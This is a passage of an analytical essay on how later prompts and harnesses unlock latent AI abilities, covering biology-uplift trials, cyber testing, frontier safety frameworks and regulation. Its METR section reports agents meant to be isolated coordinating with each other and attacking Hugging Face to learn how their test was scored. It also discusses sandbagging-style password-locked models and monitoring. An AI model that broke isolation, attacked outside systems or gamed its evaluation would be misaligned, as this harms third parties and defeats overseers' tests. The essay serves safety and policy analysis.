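Finding a flaw is only the first stage of an attack. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covers AISLE's report and a second one on public models. According to both reports, Mythos may still be better at turning a flaw into a working attack, but that lead should shrink as tools improve. So the first premise, that the ability is already there, is well supported for finding flaws but much less certain for exploiting them.

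### Agents that shared their work

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, despite this, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

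Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them gathered information for the others at the risk of failing their own task. A tester who examined one agent at a time would have missed this.

But letting agents talk to each other does not always help. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiment, three sessions won fewer medals when they could exchange messages. That experiment used a different model and far fewer agents than OpenAI's test, which included a very persistent model that the company had not released. Nobody yet has a reliable way to predict when a group of agents will do much better than its members would alone.

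The incident only partly fits the argument about early harm. No malicious group was involved, and the agents improvised their own way of working together, without a harness engineered for the purpose. This suggests the missing tool may be even easier to build than the argument assumes. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, and few attackers could afford to run tens of thousands of agents.

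The evidence is unusually detailed but incomplete. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and METR says these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information before publication, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted.

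### Trials with novices in biology

Someone who wants to misuse biology needs a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill as well as good advice. By early 2025, AI models could provide plenty of that advice. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Two trials then tested how much such models help beginners.

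| Trial | Participants | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 153 | Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory | 153 | Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer | 57 | Correct answers | about 5% | over 17% |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial from the summer of 2025. People with little or no laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, with some of the models' safety filters turned off. They worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

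The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the work, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

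AI helped novices much more in the computer trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They assigned 47 people with a technical background to work with or without AI, and had ten others alternate between the two. Accuracy was roughly 5% without AI and 17% with it, about a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

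The novices still missed much of what the models could do. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, novices using AI scored 25%, and experts without AI scored 33%. Bean and colleagues found the same kind of gap when members of the public asked chatbots about an illness. AI gave no measurable advantage on a virology task for which everyone received the key research paper, which suggests that it helped on other tasks partly by finding the right information.

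Some developers run smaller tests before a release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which ten novices used its model Beam to write a plan and ten used Kimi K3. Neither group did any laboratory work. Because both groups had AI, such a trial can show whether a new model adds risk beyond that of an existing one, but not how much risk either model adds beyond that of a search engine.

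### Untrained hands and wrong advice

One explanation for the gap between the two trials is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe healthy cells, but the beginner has to recognise them under a microscope and keep the dish sterile for weeks. In economic terms, manual skill is a complement to the software, and improving the software does not supply it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which would make sense if they needed to watch somebody do the work.

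*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the records and suggests that wrong advice mattered too. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The original study counted 56 people with AI as having asked for the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so poor laboratory skills seemed to explain most of the failures. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and counting only those people raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to as much as 41%.

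The higher figure may be an overestimate, because people who planned well may also have done the manual work more carefully. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. Bad advice has therefore probably become less of a barrier since the trial, but nobody has yet published a repeat with the newer models.

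Biosecurity researchers disagree about how high the remaining barrier is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) separates routine skills from expert judgement. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. It argues that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the routine skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) makes a similar argument, citing a Norwegian terrorist who taught himself difficult chemistry. His success shows that this is possible, but it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

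The laboratory trial partly supports them, because five people finished the core tasks in eight weeks without AI. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and a supply of materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show that a participant could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

Automation could eventually replace some of the manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and helped when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules. For now, this kind of automation moves the need for skill from the person who requests an experiment to the people who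 run the laboratory.

The trials also give little reassurance about the most skilled users, who are the focus of the argument about early harm, because neither measured what AI adds to an experienced biologist's work in a laboratory. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. Experts already have the manual skill, so they may lack only good advice, and they can judge whether that advice is right. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents can now run some specialised design software by themselves, which lets experts test many more designs and opens these tools to people who could not use them before.

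### Defenders with the same tools

A harness that can find software flaws for an attacker can also help the software's owner find them first. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it also set up Project Glasswing, in which technology companies use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. This reverses the usual order of a tooling gap, because a chosen group of defenders gets the new ability before the public, though their head start lasts only until other models catch up.

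The defenders' difficulty is that they have to find nearly everything. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, attackers have a 30% chance of finding each one, and defenders repair each one in time with probability d. If these chances are independent, the probability that attackers find at least one open flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.3 × (1 − d))²⁰

This comes to 96% if defenders repair half of the flaws, 46% if they repair nine-tenths and 6% if they repair 99%.

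In practice the chances are not independent, and this helps defenders. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so an owner who searches first removes the ones that attackers were most likely to find. Different models can notice different flaws, as they did in the tests of cheap models, and this reduces the overlap. So defenders may do better with several harnesses and models than with the single best one.

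Fixing a flaw also takes longer than finding one. Developers have to confirm that the flaw is real, then write, test and release a fix, which users then have to install. Much of this work depends on people, as did the reviews and releases that held back the gains from AI coding. An attacker can skip most of it. The premise that defenders are slower is therefore most convincing for old equipment and software that few people maintain, and less so for an online service whose owner can fix every copy in an afternoon.

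### Attempts that nobody counts

Published incidents can prove that a kind of misuse is possible, but they don't reliably show how common it is. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These could be all the attempts made or a small fraction of them, such as 1% of 500. They could also include legitimate research that only looked suspicious. All five involved scientists, which fits the view that experts matter most, but a company may also find an expert's questions easier to recognise as dangerous.

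Attempts that fail early usually leave no public record, and successful ones may stay hidden for years. A company also sees only what its own customers do, as Anthropic acknowledges in the case of the espionage campaign. Even a well-documented attack does not show how much AI contributed, because state-sponsored hackers were breaking into companies and governments long before they had language models. Measuring that contribution would require knowing what the same group could have done without the model.

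First accounts of an incident can also be wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early explanation that the agents had broken in to steal test answers, but METR's investigators later concluded that the agents had mostly been trying to understand the scoring. The same article reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wanted companies to log them systematically. Such logs would show much more clearly how often agents misbehave on the companies' own computers, but they would not cover open-weight models on private machines, where a better harness may add the most.

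## Allowing for later tooling in safety tests and rules

A developer tests a new model with the prompts and harnesses available at the time, but people may use the model for years and keep improving both. A low score on a dangerous task shows only what the testers could get the model to do, and later users may get it to do more. The developer can repeat the test later. If the result is bad, it can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back a model whose weights it has published.

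### Hard testing and safety margins

Testers can start by trying as hard as a capable attacker would. That means using the best available harness, allowing long reasoning and many attempts, and testing a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Refusals make a model look less capable than it is, and users can train them out of an open-weight model.

Testers can also train the model briefly on the dangerous task, or on a harmless stand-in for it, since anyone with the weights could do the same later. In the experiments with password-locked models, a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability. But testers need good examples of the task, and the training leaves them with a more dangerous model that they have to guard or delete.

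Neither method covers tools that nobody has invented yet. For those, a developer needs a safety margin. It sets an alarm level below the level it considers dangerous, and repeats the test before better tools could have carried the score from one to the other. If tools raise a score by a fraction g each month and the margin has to last m months, then

alarm level = danger level / (1 + g)ᵐ

Suppose better tools raise a score by 5% a month (an invented rate) and tests are six months apart. The score can then grow by a factor of 1.05⁶, or about 1.34, between tests, so the threshold for action has to be about a quarter below the danger level. If a score of 60% would be dangerous, the developer should act at 45%.

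| Time the margin has to cover | Possible growth in the score | Alarm level if 60% is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.16 times | 52% |
| 6 months | 1.34 times | 45% |
| 9 months | 1.55 times | 39% |
| 3 years | 5.8 times | 10% |

The nine-month row is more realistic than the six-month one for a developer that tests twice a year and then needs three months to build safeguards. The three-year row applies to an open-weight model that people will use for three years. Retesting doesn't shorten that period because the developer can't act on the result, so the margin has to cover the model's whole useful life.

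With a wide margin, a model that scores 50% would get safeguards it does not need yet, and legitimate users such as biologists would lose some of its help. Whether a narrow margin is enough depends heavily on the growth rate. If tools actually added 10% a month, a model that scored 44%, just under the six-month alarm, would reach 78% before the next test.

### Why smooth growth may be the wrong assumption

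The formula assumes that tooling improves steadily in small steps, but one discovery can matter more than years of such steps. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 model's score on one set of arithmetic problems more than fourfold. To allow for a jump that large, the alarm in the example would have to be set at about 13%.

Steady progress on single steps can also produce a sudden rise in success at a whole task. In the earlier example of a 50-step task, a tester who measured only single steps would see success rise from 95% to 99% and miss that success at the whole task had grown more than sevenfold.

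A percentage margin also fails when the score is zero, because any percentage increase on zero is still zero. Testers can partly solve this by giving the model thousands of tries. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is much closer to being dangerous than one that never succeeds, but an ordinary test would score both at zero.

Growth could also be slower than the formula assumes. People often find the largest improvements first, and no score can exceed 100%. So a margin based on past growth may be too wide for a model that people have used for years and too narrow for one with a new kind of ability.

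Anthropic has run into this difficulty. An early version of its safety policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In a review of the policy's first year, the company admitted that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

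The same review found that some of Anthropic's tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several answers, which were both already well known. Anthropic called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical LessWrong post about the policy, a member of the company's stress-testing team clarified that "there was significant under-elicitation" but that the models were far enough below the thresholds for it not to matter. As models get closer to the thresholds, this margin will be less able to make up for weak testing.

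### Elicitation and retesting in the companies' frameworks

The three leading American developers each publish a framework for handling severe risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025.

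| | Elicitation during tests | Testing a released model again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | no set standard in the main text | no set interval, but a risk report on all public models every 3 to 6 months |
| Google DeepMind | "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" | when a new version is materially more capable |
| OpenAI | best available harness, strongest settings and almost no refusals, plus extra training if it will release the weights | after a significant change in how it offers the model, and otherwise "as needed" |

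OpenAI is the most explicit about later tooling. In section 3.1 it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its tests, but sets no timetable. The changes that lead to new tests under section 3.2 are mostly OpenAI's own, such as letting customers train a model or adding major features. If an outsider publishes a much better harness, only the general promise applies.

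Google DeepMind also ties new tests mainly to new versions of its models. Section 1.3.2 of its framework describes alert thresholds that should go off before a model reaches a critical level. Google DeepMind may test more often if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small, but the framework doesn't say how large the buffer should be. It also warns that other people "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than its own testers, and concludes that tests should be conservative. Section 1.3.5 allows Google DeepMind to publish the weights of a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but doesn't say how many years of later tooling that judgement should cover.

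Anthropic's risk reports must include test results for every publicly deployed model, including old ones. The company could use each regular report as an occasion to retest these models with better tools, but the main text does not require new tests. A new model triggers a report outside the normal schedule if it is significantly more capable or more dangerous, but new tools for existing models do not.

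Vague clauses are still better than none. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose safety policies cover how often to test. Cohere, xAI and Nvidia also have safety policies but are not on that list.

### Schedules that later versions dropped

Earlier frameworks allowed for tooling more directly. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the original policy of September 2023, which promised tests "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements" and after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had made teams run frequent tests when they should have been improving them.

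This is a reasonable trade, but only if the developer also widens the margin. At 5% growth a month, doubling the interval between tests lowers the alarm level in the example from 52% to 45%, and a better test could easily find more than seven points of hidden ability.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the six-month rule. Under section 3.1, a new or existing model needed a full assessment once six months of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the rule is not in the main text of the later version 3.4.

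Google DeepMind dropped a similar schedule. In the first version of its framework, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and "every 3 months of fine-tuning progress" (Google DeepMind, 2024), but the risk management process in version 3.1 has no fixed interval for testing.

OpenAI missed a different kind of target. In section 4.4 of its framework, it expected to publish another update before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level of danger. On 18 August 2026, the update was still only a plan when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that its model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating two weeks later. The rating means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected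 systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was therefore rating the model together with its tools, as an attacker would use it.

The February 2026 rewrite also removed Anthropic's implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic feared falling behind less careful rivals. Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. A company under such a policy has a similar reason not to test a model's full abilities, since a weak test can keep the score below the threshold. Dropping the promise weakens that incentive, but it also means a high score has less effect on what the company does.

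Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive, mainly because the new reports reveal more about the company's reasoning. They still object that Anthropic largely assesses its own work. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of any risk report.

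### Requirements in law and checks by outsiders

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Section 2.3 repeats that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound, and adds that OpenAI uses "appropriate safety margins". For example, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

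Under Section 2.5, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". A public harness that doubles a model's score on a hacking test could be one of those conditions. This would handle sudden jumps better than a fixed schedule of assessments, because the discovery would lead to a new assessment. But the framework does not include the conditions or the size of OpenAI's margins, so outsiders can't check whether it has allowed for better tools.

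Regular reporting could reveal some of this. According to Williams and Freund, California's law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the EU's code requires safety reports similar in content to Anthropic's. If these reports gave the date of each test and the harness used, a regulator could see when a reassuring result was out of date.

Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have the same problem as developers if they see a model only before its release. If the model is open-weight, they can retest it without permission whenever a better harness appears. Like the developer, they can't recall it, but they can warn the people who would have to defend against it.

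A developer that runs its own model can also monitor how people use it. OpenAI has required monitoring of all use of Astra with tools since August 2026, and estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored use. Monitoring can catch a dangerous use even if no tester foresaw the tool behind it, but it does not cover copies of open-weight models on private machines.

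### Rules on training and data centres

Some people want governments to limit the computing power used to train AI models, or to stop the construction of new data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide, so these rules would be easier to enforce than rules about software. But they would do little to limit later improvements to existing models, because a harness can be a few hundred lines of code, a prompt is a text file, and people can share either in seconds.

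Suppose a law applies only to models trained with more than 100 units of compute, so a model trained with 30 units is exempt. If a new tool improves that model's results on some task as much as five times the training compute would, the model performs that task like one trained with 150 units. Davidson and colleagues found gains of at least this size for most of the methods they studied, though each gain applied only to certain tasks. To allow for such gains, regulators could lower the limit to 20 units, but the law would then cover many more models, most of them harmless.

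The definition of training also matters. Developers have moved abilities such as step-by-step reasoning from prompts and harnesses into post-training, so a limit that counts only the initial training would miss them. Someone who adapts an open-weight model may need less than 1% of the computing used to train the original.

Limits on data centres would slow tool-building somewhat, because engineers have to run a model many times to improve its harness, and some methods need thousands of attempts or large teams of agents. But testing a harness takes far less computing than training a leading model, and existing data centres would keep running.

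The main counter-argument is that strong models need less and less harness. Brilliantov and colleagues found that a strong agent with a few simple tools did as well as one in an elaborate harness. If that is generally true, a new model has most of its ability when training ends, and a rule that stops the training prevents most of the danger.

This is a good argument about new leading models but a weaker one about older and smaller models. In the flaw-finding tests, richer tools helped the weaker models most. Many such models would fall below a limit on training or are already public. A long pause in training would also give people more time to build tools for a fixed set of models. The gains might shrink as the easy improvements ran out, but nobody knows how soon.

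Rules on training can therefore limit how capable the next models become, but other rules would have to deal with the models people already have. Such a rule is most useful just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because a wide safety margin can't make a difference after that.

### The dispute over using latent abilities early

Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should get as much ability as they can out of existing models. The public would then see new abilities arrive in small steps and have time to adapt, whereas abilities that built up unused might all appear at once. Others reply that this speeds up AI progress and leaves less time to make AI safe.

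The argument for early use has three premises. The first is that somebody will eventually use these abilities because the tools are cheap. The second is that progress also depends on things that take time, such as building chips and training researchers, so making the easy gains now slows progress later. The third is that time is more useful later, when researchers can study dangerous abilities in models that have them and governments take the risks more seriously.

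A simple calculation shows how these premises work together. Suppose early use costs one year now, because AI advances a year further than it otherwise would have. Let r be the part of that year that slower progress later gives back, and v the value of a later year for safety compared with a year now. Early use is worthwhile if

r × v > 1

If half the year is regained later, and later years are worth twice as much, the gain equals the loss. If only a quarter is regained, later years have to be worth more than four times as much for the gain to exceed the loss. By 2023, even some people who make this argument had concluded that faster progress was harmful on balance, though less harmful than it looked.

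Opponents mostly dispute r. They argue that impressive products attract money and talented people, which speeds up the slow parts of progress too. They also doubt that every unused ability would have been used anyway, because a field can develop in many directions and an early success can determine which one it takes. A preliminary, unpublished comparison of AI with other technologies found no sign that progress slowed after large advances, though it used limited data and no rigorous statistics.

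The opponents' case has become stronger since AI began writing much of the leading companies' code. A better programming harness now helps its owner develop the next model. If this effect is large enough, early use speeds up later progress, r becomes negative, and no value of v makes early use worthwhile.

The strongest objection is that restraint by careful developers may achieve little, because people who test less may produce the same ability a few months later. In the dated cases, the missing tool was one sentence or a modest program, and outsiders found or built several of these tools. The objection is convincing for simple prompts and harnesses, but much less so for methods that need expensive training or a company's private knowledge.

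OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for gradual exposure, because seeing a dangerous ability in use made the company more careful. After the break-in and the early signs about Astra, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, tightened security and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But the ability came to light during a test, so the warning didn't require a public product.

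Developers could therefore look hard for dangerous abilities in private and warn the people who need to prepare, which would bring part of the benefit without most of the drawbacks. Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of Mythos, came close to this. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's account of what it found, and the developer's engineers could still use the new tools to speed up their research. The approach works better when there is an obvious defence, such as repairing software flaws, than when a warning would mainly tell attackers what is possible.
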